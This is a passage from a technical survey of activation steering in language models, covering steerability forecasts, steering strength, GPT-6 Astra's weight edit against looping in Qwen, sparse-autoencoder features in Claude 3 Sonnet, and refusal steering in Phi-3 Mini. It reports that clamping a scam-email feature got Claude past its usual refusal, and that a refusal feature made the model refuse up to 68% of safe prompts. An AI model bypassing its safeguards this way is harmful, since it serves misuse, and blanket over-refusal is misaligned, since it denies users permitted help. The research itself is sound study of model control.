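Billa tested the forecast on 24 families of concepts, each with two possible answers, about 22 items per answer and a consistent prompt format. The highest A_lin in any layer predicted the largest increase in the target's probability, with rank correlations between 0.86 and 0.91 in five models. In Llama 3.1 8B, A_lin for continents reached 0.70, and steering raised the probability of the target continent by 0.77. Concepts about whether a number is odd or even had an A_lin below 0.05, and steering typically changed their probabilities by less than 0.01.

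These correlations depend on the concepts being similar in form. Across five less uniform families, such as arithmetic, geography and analogies, the correlation was 0.18 and not significant. A developer choosing between real behaviours is more likely to face such a mixture. A_lin was also close to zero on most prompts that the model answered incorrectly, so a low value may sometimes mean only that the model can't produce the right answer.

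A second network, trained to extract the answer from an activation, often succeeded many layers before A_lin rose above zero. Billa concludes that a model can hold information in a form that we cannot use by adding a simple vector. For the factual concepts in Gemma 2 2B, steering had no effect at the middle layer and worked only in late layers where the output step could already decode the answer.

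That rule does not apply to every behaviour. Panickssery and colleagues got their largest effects at layer 13 of 32, and Billa steered refusal from the middle of a small Llama model. When a vector is added that early, the many layers that follow can turn it into something the output step can use. A_lin looks most reliable for single-token answers, the only kind Billa used to test the correlations.

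### Forecasts from the first few tokens

In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) forecast the outcome of steering after it has begun. They generated 1.4 million steered answers from three small models, covering 150 concepts, 50 prompts and many steering strengths. The concepts ranged from using emojis to adopting the persona of a caring peer. A language model labelled each answer as under-steered (the concept is missing), successful, or over-steered (the answer no longer makes sense), and its labels agreed well with human annotators' labels.

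Over the whole range of strengths, between 11% and 23% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model and on how the researchers built the vector. These rates include many strengths that were plainly too low or too high, so they understate what a well-chosen strength could achieve. But the range of strengths that worked differed greatly between concepts, and for some it was very narrow.

To forecast the outcome, the researchers let the steered model write up to six tokens, then ran the same tokens through the unsteered model and compared the activations at several layers. Because the text is identical, any difference comes from the steering. A classifier trained on these comparisons predicted which of the three outcomes would follow. They scored it by macro-F1, which gives the three outcomes equal weight and is 1 for perfect predictions. For difference-in-means vectors, the classifier scored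 about 0.80 on concepts from its training data and 0.72 on new ones.

This forecast can save developers from generating and judging bad answers, but they can't use it to decide whether to build a vector, because it requires the vector, a strength and the start of an answer. Unlike the forecasts from training activations and A_lin, it also covers free text.

### Fifty behaviours with no link to separation

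In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) tested a forecast from training data on free text. They built vectors for 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, including personality traits, pirates, punctuation habits and famous scientists. The gap between positive and negative examples did not predict how strongly the steered answers showed the behaviour, as scored by GPT-4.1 (the correlation was −0.045). With 50 behaviours, a 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.32 to 0.24, so chance is unlikely to have hidden a relationship as strong as the one Bhattarai and Alhanai found.

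| Study | Basis of the forecast | Measure of success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braun | Agreement and d′ | Change in multiple-choice scores | Both linked to success in 36 datasets |
| Bhattarai and Alhanai | Signal-to-noise ratio | Change in multiple-choice scores | Correlation 0.76 |
| Billa | A_lin | Change in probability of a one-token answer | Rank correlation 0.86–0.91 |
| Fan and colleagues | First few steered tokens | Judged free text | Macro-F1 about 0.7 on new concepts |
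| Bas and Novak | Gap between examples | Judged free text | Correlation −0.045 |

The studies define separation differently. Bas and Novak used the raw gap without dividing it by the spread. Two behaviours with a gap of 4 would therefore have the same separation even if their standard deviations were 1 and 8, which give d′ values of 4 and 0.5. They also describe the gap inconsistently, in one place as a difference between activations and in another as a difference between the trait scores of the example answers, which would not measure the vector.

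The multiple-choice studies measured success by how much steering changed the model's preference, whereas Bas and Novak measured the level of the trait after steering. With their measure, a behaviour that the model already shows will score highly even if the vector does nothing. Trait scores also rose at low steering strengths and fell at high ones as the text became incoherent, so a larger gap might raise the score at one strength and lower it at another.

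So the results do not directly contradict each other, but the successful forecasts may not work on free text. The early Llama 2 results give reason to doubt that they would, since the refusal vector had a large effect on multiple-choice answers and none on written ones. A direct test would compute d′ or the signal-to-noise ratio for behaviours like Bas and Novak's, and compare it with how much steering changes the trait score. For now, good separation is evidence that a vector will shift multiple-choice answers, but much weaker evidence that it will change what a model writes.

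Bas and Novak suggest that the type of behaviour is a better guide to whether steering will work. Steering produced personality traits about as well as a prompt did (91 against 88 out of 100) but was much worse than a prompt at imitating public figures (51 against 89). They think a vector can shift a tendency but cannot supply facts about someone's life.

### Which activations to build the vector from

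A vector may be weak because its activations were recorded in the wrong place, which forecasts do not account for. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) varied the source of the vector when steering three models to mention a given thing, adopt a style, refuse, or talk nonsense. The source text was an instruction to show the behaviour, an answer that showed it, or both. From each text, they took either the activation at the last token or the average over all tokens. They counted an attempt as successful if the answer showed the behaviour and was still readable.

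| Source text | Last token | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 0.476 | 0.333 |
| Instruction and answer | 0.248 | 0.426 |
| Answer only | 0.216 | 0.198 |

These success rates are the best found across many layers and strengths, so a first attempt would probably do worse. The most effective source was the point at which the model was about to produce the behaviour, with no example of the behaviour itself. Averaging over finished answers, a common way to build style vectors, was the least effective.

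Ye and colleagues then wrote prompts that stop just before the behaviour appears. For a vector about dogs, the model reads an instruction and several answers that mention a dog, then an unfinished answer that breaks off after "with my". The activation at that last word gave the best results in all three models. They improved the vectors further by subtracting the activation for the same unfinished answer without the material about dogs, which removes the part of the activation that comes from the ending's wording.

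Contrastive activation addition may work partly because it records activations at the answer letter. The letter comes after the model's choice but just before its explanation, so an activation recorded there may represent the explanation the model is about to write.

Braun's comparison of training prompts seems to contradict this. Some of those prompts also ended just before the answer, and the resulting vectors steered no better than those from the standard recipe. But Braun tested on multiple-choice questions at one layer and one strength, whereas Ye and colleagues judged free text and searched for the best setting. The source of the vector may matter more when the model must sustain a behaviour over a whole answer than when it only picks a letter.

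## Setting the strength: a direction against repetition in Qwen

Once researchers have a steering vector, they still have to choose its strength. In November 2026, OpenAI's AI model GPT-6 Astra built a direction for repetitive text and used it to edit the weights of a small Qwen model. In *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, Barry (2026) reports from the logs that Astra took 15 minutes to find the direction and about eight hours to choose where and how strongly to apply it.

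### Why more strength eventually stops helping

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) analyses the effect of α mathematically in a model much simpler than a real language model. The simplified model has one activation for each text and a single linear output step. Each concept is a separate set of tokens, and the model has learned its training data perfectly. Steering adds αv to the activation, where v is a difference in means.

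Because the output step is linear, steering adds αm to a token's score, where m is the score that v alone gives the token. If p is the token's probability without steering, its new probability is proportional to

p × exp(αm)

A token gains probability as long as its m is above the average m of all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. That average rises with α, because tokens with a high m take a growing share of the total. It eventually overtakes almost every token. Suppose a vector for dogs has m = 2 for "terrier", 1 for "dog" and 0 for "car", and these are the only possible next tokens:

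| α | "terrier" | "dog" | "car" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 9.0% | 90.0% |
| 1 | 6.1% | 20.1% | 73.9% |
| 2 | 25.9% | 31.5% | 42.6% |
| 3 | 59.8% | 26.8% | 13.3% |
| 4 | 83.7% | 13.8% | 2.5% |

The probability of "dog" peaks at about α = 2.25 and then declines, even though the vector represents dogs. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that most tokens follow this pattern, and that tokens outside the target concept peak earlier than tokens within it. At middle strengths, therefore, the concept is likely and several words remain plausible. At higher strengths, the probability concentrates on the few tokens with the highest m. The researchers found the predicted patterns in eleven real language models.

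The loss measures how badly the model predicts its training text. Under the same assumptions, it is a convex function of α because the scores are linear in α. For a perfectly trained model, the loss is lowest at α = 0 and rises on both sides, slowly at first and then roughly in a straight line, so even a well-chosen strength makes the model slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

The position of each peak also depends on the probabilities before steering, which differ from text to text. If "terrier" starts at 0.1% and "car" at 90.9%, "dog" peaks at about α = 3.4 instead. So a strength that suits one prompt can be too weak or too strong for another, which is one reason to vary it with the input.

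### How Astra built its edit

Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, asked Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B better at mathematics without gradients, the calculations that ordinary training uses to adjust weights. Astra could analyse the weights in Python and run Qwen on up to 50 batches of text. In its thinking mode, Qwen writes out its reasoning before answering, but it often repeats the same few lines until it runs out of tokens, a problem noted in its documentation. According to Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, Astra's prompt listed this looping as a possible problem but included no instructions for fixing it.

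Astra confirmed that Qwen was looping and wrote four pairs of short texts. Each pair had one text with productive reasoning and one with a looping version of it. The direction u is the difference in means between the looping and productive texts, scaled to length 1.

Astra then edited the feed-forward parts of layers 15 and 19. The last step in each is a matrix with 3,584 columns, whose weighted sum goes into the residual stream. Some columns point partly along u and so push the model towards looping. Astra subtracted a multiple α of that component and tried several settings on practice problems:

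| Edit to layers 15 and 19 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | about 9% |
| All columns, α = 1 | 33% |
| All columns, α = 2 | 43% |
| All columns, α = 3 | 48% |
| Random direction | 12.5% |
| 64 columns per layer, α = 6 | 55% |

Astra used a fresh batch of problems for each setting, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. The final edit used α = 6 on the 64 columns per layer that wrote the most u on looping text. It covered 131,072 weights, about 0.016% of the model.

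| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 21.0% | 62.3% |
| MATH-500 answers that hit the 32,768-token limit | 93.0% | 33.1% |

The fall in the last row is what one would expect from the direction's label. In *A Bias in Disguise*, Syed (2026) also tested the edited model with thinking mode off. Its MATH-500 score was slightly lower than the original's (37.2% against 41.0%), though that difference could be chance, and its GSM8K and coding scores were slightly higher.

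### Why the weight edit is a form of steering

Let a be the list of 3,584 numbers that enter the output matrix W, and let wⱼ be column j of W. The feed-forward part adds Wa = Σ aⱼwⱼ to the residual stream. In the columns it selected, Astra replaced wⱼ with

wⱼ − α(u·wⱼ)u

Every selected column changes by a multiple of the same vector u, which makes this a rank-one change. The new output is

W′a = Wa − α [Σ aⱼ(u·wⱼ)] u

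where the sum runs over the selected columns. The term in square brackets is a single number, the amount of u that those columns were writing. The edited layer therefore produces exactly what the original layer would produce if someone added u to its output with strength

s(a) = −α Σ aⱼ(u·wⱼ)

The strength here is a weighted sum of the current values in a, so it changes from token to token, whereas ordinary steering uses the same strength for every token. Wang and colleagues centre their analysis on this difference, treating the edit as a special case of steering along a fixed direction, with a strength that depends linearly on the current activation.

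At α = 1 the selected columns stop writing along u, and at α = 6 they write five times as much as before in the opposite direction. Syed found that the 64 columns in layer 15 originally wrote an average of 0.098 along u on looping text and 0.063 on finished reasoning. Multiplying by 6 gives pushes of about 0.59 and 0.38, so the edit pushes harder when the model is looping but still quite hard when nothing is wrong.

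A weight edit can also have nearly the same effect as steering with a fixed strength. Syed trained four columns in Qwen's first three layers on the model's own correct answers. The numbers that multiply these columns hardly vary, so changing the columns adds nearly the same vector at every token. To check this, Syed added a fixed vector in each of the three layers of the unedited model. With these vectors, the model scored 45.8% on 96 MATH-500 problems, compared with 42.7% for the edited model and 11.5% for the original.

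### Choosing the strength from the data

The formula for s(a) let Astra choose only α and the columns. Barry instead searched directly for the best weights on a. The weights had to push away from u by at least a certain amount on looping tokens, push very little on productive ones, and change as few columns as possible. These conditions are linear, so linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can handle them in about a minute. With eight columns per layer, an eighth of Astra's number, Barry's edit scored 51.7% on MATH-500, compared with 50.9% for Astra's in the same test.

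Wang and colleagues kept Astra's direction and trained a "sensing vector" whose product with the current activation is the strength of the edit. They report that training this vector made the edit more effective.

They also found that Astra's short synthetic texts gave a substantially better direction than Qwen's real answers, probably because the two texts in a synthetic pair differ in little except repetition. In real answers, loops come late and probably more often on hard problems, so a difference in means would also reflect length and difficulty. GPT-2's direction for singular and plural had the same flaw, since it partly tracked sentence complexity. Barry found a smaller gap. A direction from real answers scored 47.8% on MATH-500, compared with 51.7% for Astra's, and did slightly better on IFEval. But Barry fitted new column weights for each direction, which may have compensated for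 a poorer direction.

### A strength for every token

The sensing vector comes from a more general method. In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2026), the researchers replace the activation h at each layer with

h + (c·h + b)d

where d is a fixed direction of length 1, c is the sensing vector and b is a constant. If c is zero, this is ordinary steering with strength b. The researchers take d from a classifier or a difference in means. They then freeze the model and train only c and b, so that the steered model predicts the desired answers in a small set of examples. (Activation capping, which intervenes only when a projection leaves its normal range, is another way to make steering depend on the input.)

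Hsu and colleagues tested the method on 11 tasks in four models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The tasks included writing C++ when the prompt doesn't name a language, translating into Chinese or French, and avoiding repetition. Each task had ten examples for training the strength and 50 test prompts. The method had a higher average score than fixed-strength steering in all four models, with each of three techniques for finding the direction. It also matched or beat two forms of light fine-tuning trained on the same examples. In one demonstration, it used a single direction to make one field of a structured answer more positive and another more negative while copying a third unchanged, which no fixed strength can do.

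The comparison with ordinary steering is somewhat uneven, because the baseline has one tuned number shared by all layers, while the new method trains about 131,000 numbers in Llama 3.1 8B. Part of the gain may come from having a separate strength in each layer, or from training more numbers. An existing method that varies the strength by input but scales all layers by one number did no better than fixed-strength steering.

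When researchers train the strength, successful steering is also weaker evidence of what the direction represents. On several tasks, Hsu and colleagues could steer with a random direction, or with a single neuron in each layer, once they had trained the sensing vectors, though these usually worked less well than the directions from classifiers. A researcher who trains the strength for a meaningful direction should therefore train it for the random control too, because otherwise the control will look weaker than it is.

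### How much Qwen needed a varying strength

Whether Syed's nearly constant push or Astra's edit works better depends on the token limit. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, Syed's edit of 1,398 weights scored 39.5% on MATH-500 and Astra's scored 6.7%. At 32,768 tokens, Astra's scored 52.1% and Syed's scored 45.7%. Under Astra's edit, the model still reasoned at great length, with a median answer of 23,000 tokens, but more of its answers eventually ended. Syed's edit made the model finish early, often with a wrong answer.

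Syed then added a larger edit of 139,750 weights to Astra's at several strengths:

| Strength of Syed's edit | MATH-500 | Hit the token limit | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Astra's edit alone) | 52.1% | 32.0% | 21,966 |
| 0.25 | 59.8% | 20.9% | 17,483 |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 8.2% | 11,523 |
| 1 | 49.7% | 0.5% | 4,382 |

Increasing the strength always reduced the number of unfinished answers, as intended. Accuracy peaked at a middle strength, because at full strength the model also cut short reasoning it needed. Syed compared the strengths on the test problems themselves, so the 62.2% is slightly inflated, but both weaker settings beat Astra's edit by a wide margin.

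### Native weight editing or ordinary steering

Takehi and colleagues present the edit as an example of "weight-space programming", in which a language model works out what parts of a network compute and rewrites them. They expect language models to take over the optimisation of neural networks from today's training algorithms. They interpret the Qwen result more modestly, as Astra removing an obstacle that was hiding an ability. When they gave Astra the same task with Gemma 3 270M, a Google model that rarely loops, the MATH-500 score rose from 6.8% to at most 7.7%.

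Wang and colleagues think Astra acted like a clever researcher who combined known steering techniques with synthetic data. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, objects that the blog post groups this experiment with others in which Astra read raw weights without tools. For Qwen, Astra wrote Python and ran the model repeatedly, as a human engineer would. The derivation above supports these critics on the mechanism, since steering could do everything the edit does. The prompt had pointed to looping, but Astra found the direction and a workable strength without a person choosing them.

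The size of the improvement also depends on the baseline. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) cites a rerun in which the unedited model scored 44–52% with the same token limit and thinking mode off, which is the default. By that comparison, the edited model with thinking mode on did about as well as the unedited model with it off.

Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, points out that Takehi and colleagues ran Astra only once for each limit on model runs, and that with 25 runs instead of 50 the edited model reached 14.1% on MATH-500. Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*, have since repeated the search three times with 50 runs each. The gains were 29.45, 5.00 and 27.30 percentage points. All three searches ended with edits to the output matrix of layer 23, which the original edit had not changed, and the most successful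 changed only 1,023 weights. In a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model that already scored 97.7%, the candidate edit that did best on practice problems lowered the test score by 0.35 points, and Astra kept the original weights.

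## Concept features in Claude 3 Sonnet: the Golden Gate Bridge and social bias

A difference in means, such as Astra's direction for repetition, requires someone to choose a behaviour to look for first. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a large dictionary of directions from a model's activations, and people then work out what each direction represents. In 2024 Anthropic, which develops Claude, used this method to find millions of possible control parameters in Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models at the time. It showed one to the public in May and tested 29 on benchmarks in October.

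### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A network can represent more concepts than there are numbers in an activation, because a space of many dimensions has a huge number of almost perpendicular directions. Researchers call this superposition. If each activation mixes only a few of these concepts, it should be possible to recover them. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three sparse autoencoders to recover them from the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. The smallest had about 1 million features and the largest about 34 million.

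A sparse autoencoder has two parts. The encoder takes an activation x and computes how active each feature is:

fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ·x + bᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a learned vector and bᵢ a learned constant for feature i. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from the active features:

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ

where dᵢ is the feature's direction and b is a learned vector that stays the same for every input. So each feature has two vectors. The encoder's eᵢ determines when the feature is active, and the decoder's dᵢ is what the feature contributes to the activation.

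Training adjusts all these numbers to minimise the average of

|x − x̂|² + λ Σ fᵢ|dᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds an amount for every active feature and so favours descriptions that use few of them. Templeton and colleagues set λ to 5, so a feature with activity 2 and a direction of length 1 adds 10 to the penalty and is worth using only if it lowers the squared error by more than 10. The penalty includes the length |dᵢ| because the autoencoder could otherwise keep the penalty small by making the activities tiny and the directions very long.

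On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token, and the reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, leaving about 12 million that were. These did not cover every concept the model could use. For example, Claude could list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them.

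### How a feature gets its label

A new feature is identified only by a number. To label it, researchers run a large collection of text through the model, pull out the passages where the feature is most active, and look for what they have in common. Because there are millions of features, a language model has to write most of the descriptions.

Almost all the passages that most strongly activated feature 31164353 in the largest dictionary mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge. Other bridges, monuments and San Francisco landmarks activated it more weakly. The feature also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder's training data contained only text. It was the most active feature on the opening of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages.

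To check labels like this one, Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, rate how well about 1,000 activating passages matched each description. For four features with simple meanings, it rated the passages that strongly activated them as close matches. The opposite check, whether a feature is active on all text about its concept, was harder to do rigorously. Neither check changes the model, so both test only which text activates the feature.

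### Clamping, step by step

To use a feature as a control parameter, the researchers held its activity at a chosen value c:

1. Run the model as far as the middle layer and take the activation x.
2. Compute the feature activities and the reconstruction x̂.
3. Subtract to get the error term, x − x̂, which is everything the autoencoder failed to capture.
4. Replace fᵢ with c, leave the other activities alone, and compute a new reconstruction.
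5. Add the error term back and pass the result to the next layer.

They did this at every position in the text, including the user's question. Without the last step, the model would lose the part of the activation that the autoencoder missed, and its behaviour would probably change even if they hadn't modified any features.

A small example shows what the procedure amounts to. Let x = (4, 3), with two active features whose directions are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) and whose activities are 2 and 3. Leaving out the constant b, the reconstruction is (3.8, 2.4) and the error term is (0.2, 0.6). Clamping the second feature to 10 gives a new reconstruction of (8, 8), and adding the error back gives (8.2, 8.6). Adding 7 × (0.6, 0.8) directly to x gives the same answer. In general,

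x′ = x + (c − fᵢ)dᵢ

On text unrelated to the feature, fᵢ is zero, so clamping adds the same vector, cdᵢ, at every token, just as ordinary steering with a fixed strength does. The two methods differ only where the feature is already active, because clamping then adds less. Clamping a projection, as in the earlier examples, would measure the current amount along dᵢ itself, but here the encoder uses a separate vector to measure it.

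Templeton and colleagues expressed c as a multiple of the highest activity they had seen for the feature. They usually had to go beyond that maximum to get interesting results. They suspect this is because a concept normally activates several related features together, while clamping changes only one. They mostly tried values of c between −10 and 10. At around 100 times the maximum, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely.

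### Golden Gate Claude

In the best-known example, Anthropic's researchers clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum activation. When asked about its physical form, Claude normally answered that it was an AI model and had none. With the feature clamped, its answer began "I am the Golden Gate Bridge", according to Anthropic's announcement of the paper. The clamped model brought up the bridge in reply to almost any question, even when it was irrelevant.

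Anthropic then put a version called Golden Gate Claude online for 24 hours. It suggested spending $10 on the bridge toll, and it wrote a love story about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. In *Golden Gate Claude*, the developer Simon Willison describes asking the model for pelican names. Its first suggestion was "Golden Gate", because the bridge's orange colour and suspension cables supposedly suited the bird.

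Other features had effects that matched their labels. Clamping a feature for errors in code to a high value made the model report an error in a correct program. Doing the same to a feature that was active on scam emails made the model write a scam email, which it would normally refuse to do.

These were real predictions, since the labels came only from reading text and the researchers tested them on prompts where the features had been inactive. But the researchers chose features with clear meanings and presented individual answers, so the examples cannot show how often a label predicts the effect. Selection also affects their comparison with difference-in-means vectors built from one or two examples of each kind, because they already knew that the feature worked in all seven cases they compared. The vectors worked about as well as the features in two cases and had no useful effect in the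 other five. The researchers expected that vectors built from more data might do as well as features or better.

### Testing 29 features

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) replaced single answers with benchmarks. Durmus, Ganguli and others at the company took 29 features related to social bias and political ideology from the largest dictionary and varied each one's strength from −20 to 20, a range they describe as arbitrary. They ran every feature on every test:

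- MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, and PubMedQA, which covers medical research, measured general ability.
- BBQ, a set of questions designed to reveal stereotypes, measured nine kinds of social bias, including age, gender and disability.
- Multiple-choice questions written by a language model measured opinions on abortion and immigration.

General ability held up reasonably well at steering strengths between −5 and 5 for all 29 features and fell sharply outside that range. Anthropic's *Appendix to Evaluating Feature Steering* shows how one answer changes as the strength rises. With no steering, the answer uses both "he" and "she". At 5 it shifts to gender in nursing, and at 12 it shifts to the shortage of men in primary schools and starts to become ungrammatical. The study refers readers to the May paper for its method. If both measured strength in the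 same units, Golden Gate Claude ran at twice the upper limit of 5.

Within the range from −5 to 5, some features did what their labels suggested and others did not:

| Feature | What changed | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-life and anti-abortion stance | Anti-abortion answers | +50% |
| Left-wing political ideologies | Anti-abortion answers | −47% |
| Left-wing political ideologies | Anti-immigration answers | from 25% to almost 0% |
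| Gender bias awareness | Gender bias | +10% |
| Gender bias awareness | Age bias | +13% |
| Pro-life and anti-abortion stance | Anti-immigration answers | +21.6% |
| A feature about immigration | Anti-immigration answers | +3.9% |

The first three results are easy to predict from the labels. The fourth is on the right topic, but someone who increased "gender bias awareness" to make the model less biased would have made it more biased. Anthropic points out that a label describes the subject of the text that activates a feature and doesn't necessarily show whether the feature increases or decreases anything.

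The last three results are harder to explain. The gender feature had a larger effect on age bias than on gender bias, although text about age doesn't necessarily activate it. The anti-abortion feature changed answers about immigration more than five times as much as the immigration feature did. Opposition to abortion and opposition to immigration often go together in American politics, and a model trained on human writing could easily have learned the link. The researchers likewise suggest the features may represent correlated concepts.

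Turning up "Multiple perspectives and balance" or "Neutrality and impartiality" unexpectedly tended to lower all nine kinds of bias. At a strength of 5, the first feature cut age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7%, though overall bias fell by only about 3%. It did not lower accuracy on BBQ, but the neutrality feature may have lowered it slightly. These two features were the best of 29 on the same questions used to find them, so the reductions in bias could be smaller on new questions.

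A third feature, "Political neutrality and independence", raised the share of anti-abortion answers from 32% to 50%. Anthropic interprets 50% as neutral, but a model that picked between two opposing answers at random would get the same score.

The measurements were also noisy because the researchers estimated each probability from ten sampled answers. With so many combinations of features and tests, some unexpected changes would appear by chance, and the researchers report no comparison with random directions. However, in a small additional experiment on abortion and immigration, prompts also had off-target effects, comparable to those of steering.

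### Why a label can fail to predict an effect

The researchers had identified features by the text that activates them, and their main lesson was that this text does not necessarily match what the features do to the output. Xu and colleagues drew the same distinction for image features. In the equations above, the label describes when eᵢ·x is large, whereas steering adds dᵢ. Training fits the two vectors together to reconstruct activations, but its objective does not include their effect on the model's answer.

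Templeton and colleagues had already measured part of this gap. On two example prompts, they switched features off one at a time and recorded how much the model's prediction changed. The size of the change had a correlation of only 0.12 with how active the feature had been, so a feature's activity poorly predicted its effect on the answer.

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) describes a feature that was strongly active on the word "primary". When the researchers turned it up, the model repeated "school", as if "primary" had been the previous word. The feature predicted what follows the text that activates it. The paper proposes choosing features by their effect on the output instead of by their activating text.

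A feature's label can also be accurate at one steering strength but not at another. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) studied features that were most active where a model disclaims being human. Under steering, their effect switched to a different style, a contemplative voice in a small Qwen model and a collective "we" in a small Gemma model. The researchers also found three features that they could suppress one at a time without much harm, but suppressing all three together reduced the answers on unrelated tasks to placeholder text.

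### The Eiffel Tower in a smaller model

Outside researchers could not repeat the Claude experiments because Anthropic does not release the model's weights. In one attempted replication, researchers instead tried to make Llama 3.1 8B Instruct talk constantly about the Eiffel Tower, using a layer 15 feature that activated on text clearly about the tower.

The right strength depended on the question. When asked "Who are you?", the model described itself as a large metal structure at a strength of 8 and produced repetitive gibberish at 11. When asked for business ideas, it showed no obvious effect at 8 and clearly mentioned the tower at 11. The best compromise was about half the length of a typical activation at that layer, or roughly twice the feature's highest recorded activity. Golden Gate Claude had remained coherent at ten times the maximum. It isn't clear whether the difference comes from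 the model's size, the autoencoder or the particular feature.

A language model graded answers to 400 new prompts from 0 to 2 on three criteria. At the best steering strength, the steered model averaged 1.03 for mentioning the tower, 1.35 for following the instruction and 0.78 for fluency. Each answer's overall score was the harmonic mean of its three grades, which is zero if any grade is zero. The steered model's overall score averaged 0.44, compared with 1.67 for an unsteered model whose prompt told it to mention the Eiffel Tower in every answer. Since the harmonic mean of the steered model's three averages is about 1.0, many of its answers must have scored zero on at least one criterion to bring the overall average down to 0.44.

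Clamping included the tower more reliably than adding a fixed vector, without making the text less fluent. Discouraging the model from repeating tokens also helped. Steering eight Eiffel Tower features across four layers was only slightly better than steering one, perhaps because the features were redundant. (Systematic comparisons with prompting and fine-tuning cover many more concepts.)

### Coffee, coffins and tennis

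In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tested a wider range of features in Llama 3.1 8B, using public autoencoders with about 32,000 features per layer. They reproduced the basic results. A coffee feature in layer 18 was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese. Turning it up changed the model's favourite drink from a margarita to coffee, and turning it down removed coffee from a sentence about Swedish breakfasts.

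Other labels did not hold up so well:

- A layer 29 feature labelled "references to coffee" was also active on "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it, the model completed a sentence about a funeral with "casket", so the feature seems to represent the letters "coff".
- Turning up a tennis feature changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer at strength 1 and to tennis at strength 2.
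- A feature for coffee and health produced coffee at strength 5 and hot tea at 6 and 8.
- A feature for pigeons "and airborne topics" changed the example of a bird from a hummingbird to an American robin, and never to a pigeon.

Three features in different layers were all labelled "references to coffee", but they activated on different text and had different effects. Within layer 18, five coffee features had labels that implied distinct specialities, such as café culture or wine and coffee. The researchers chose ten terms to suit each label, but the features did not consistently respond most to their own terms, so the labels were little help in choosing among them.

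Ronge and colleagues present these as examples and do not estimate how common such failures are. Each steering result is a single short continuation, generated with some randomness. The soccer answer at strength 1 might therefore mean only that weak steering switched the model from one likely answer to another. The coffin case is stronger evidence against the label, because the activating text and the steering effect both support the same alternative interpretation.

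They also object to the safe range from −5 to 5 in Claude. They argue that good MMLU scores do not show that steering works within this range, because a feature that does nothing would not damage general ability either. The ability tests alone cannot show that steering works, but at the same strengths, at least some of the features had large effects on answers to the political questions.

### Refusals and general ability in Phi-3 Mini

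In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) looked for a feature that would make Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, refuse dangerous requests more often. Because feature labels can be misleading, they chose it by its effect. They asked the model how to make a Molotov cocktail and found fewer than 100 features that were active on at least two tokens of its refusal. They then clamped candidate features to an activation of 12 and measured refusals on 250 other prompts. Feature 22373 had the strongest and most consistent effect.

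The full results compare two clamp values with a system prompt that told the model to consider safety before answering. These clamp values are not on the same scale as those used for Claude.

| Measure | No change | System prompt | Clamped to 10 | Clamped to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts refused (Wild Guard) | 58.3% | 69.5% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Safe prompts refused (Wild Guard) | 6.0% | 18.1% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
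| MMLU | 68.8% | 68.0% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 65.0% | 67.2% | 60.1% | 53.8% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 82.5% | 83.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

The effect on the target behavior was large. Clamping the feature to 12 also lowered the success rate of attacks spread over several turns from 56% to 33%, though the system prompt lowered it to 29%.

One would expect turning up a refusal feature to cause some extra refusals of safe prompts, but not the loss of general ability. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the benchmark answers, so the model was attempting the questions and getting them wrong. On MMLU, where random guessing would score 25%, it developed a strong preference for option C.

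To test whether the damage was specific to refusal, they clamped a feature that made the model talk about Western philosophy. Accuracy fell again, in some cases by more than with the refusal feature, and in one answer the model credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The damage therefore seems to come largely from forcing a feature to a high value, whatever it represents. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, clamping a refusal feature raised refusals of unsafe Wild Guard prompts from 60% to 80% and lowered MMLU accuracy from 68% to 59%.

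Phi-3 Mini does not appear to have a safe range like Claude's. Its answers mostly began to change only at clamp values above about 10, and by then its MMLU score had already fallen by ten percentage points. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a dictionary larger than theirs, which had only 24,576 features, might contain more precise ones. They also suggest steering only when a separate classifier finds a prompt suspicious, so that it doesn't affect ordinary questions.

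### Language features compared with prompting

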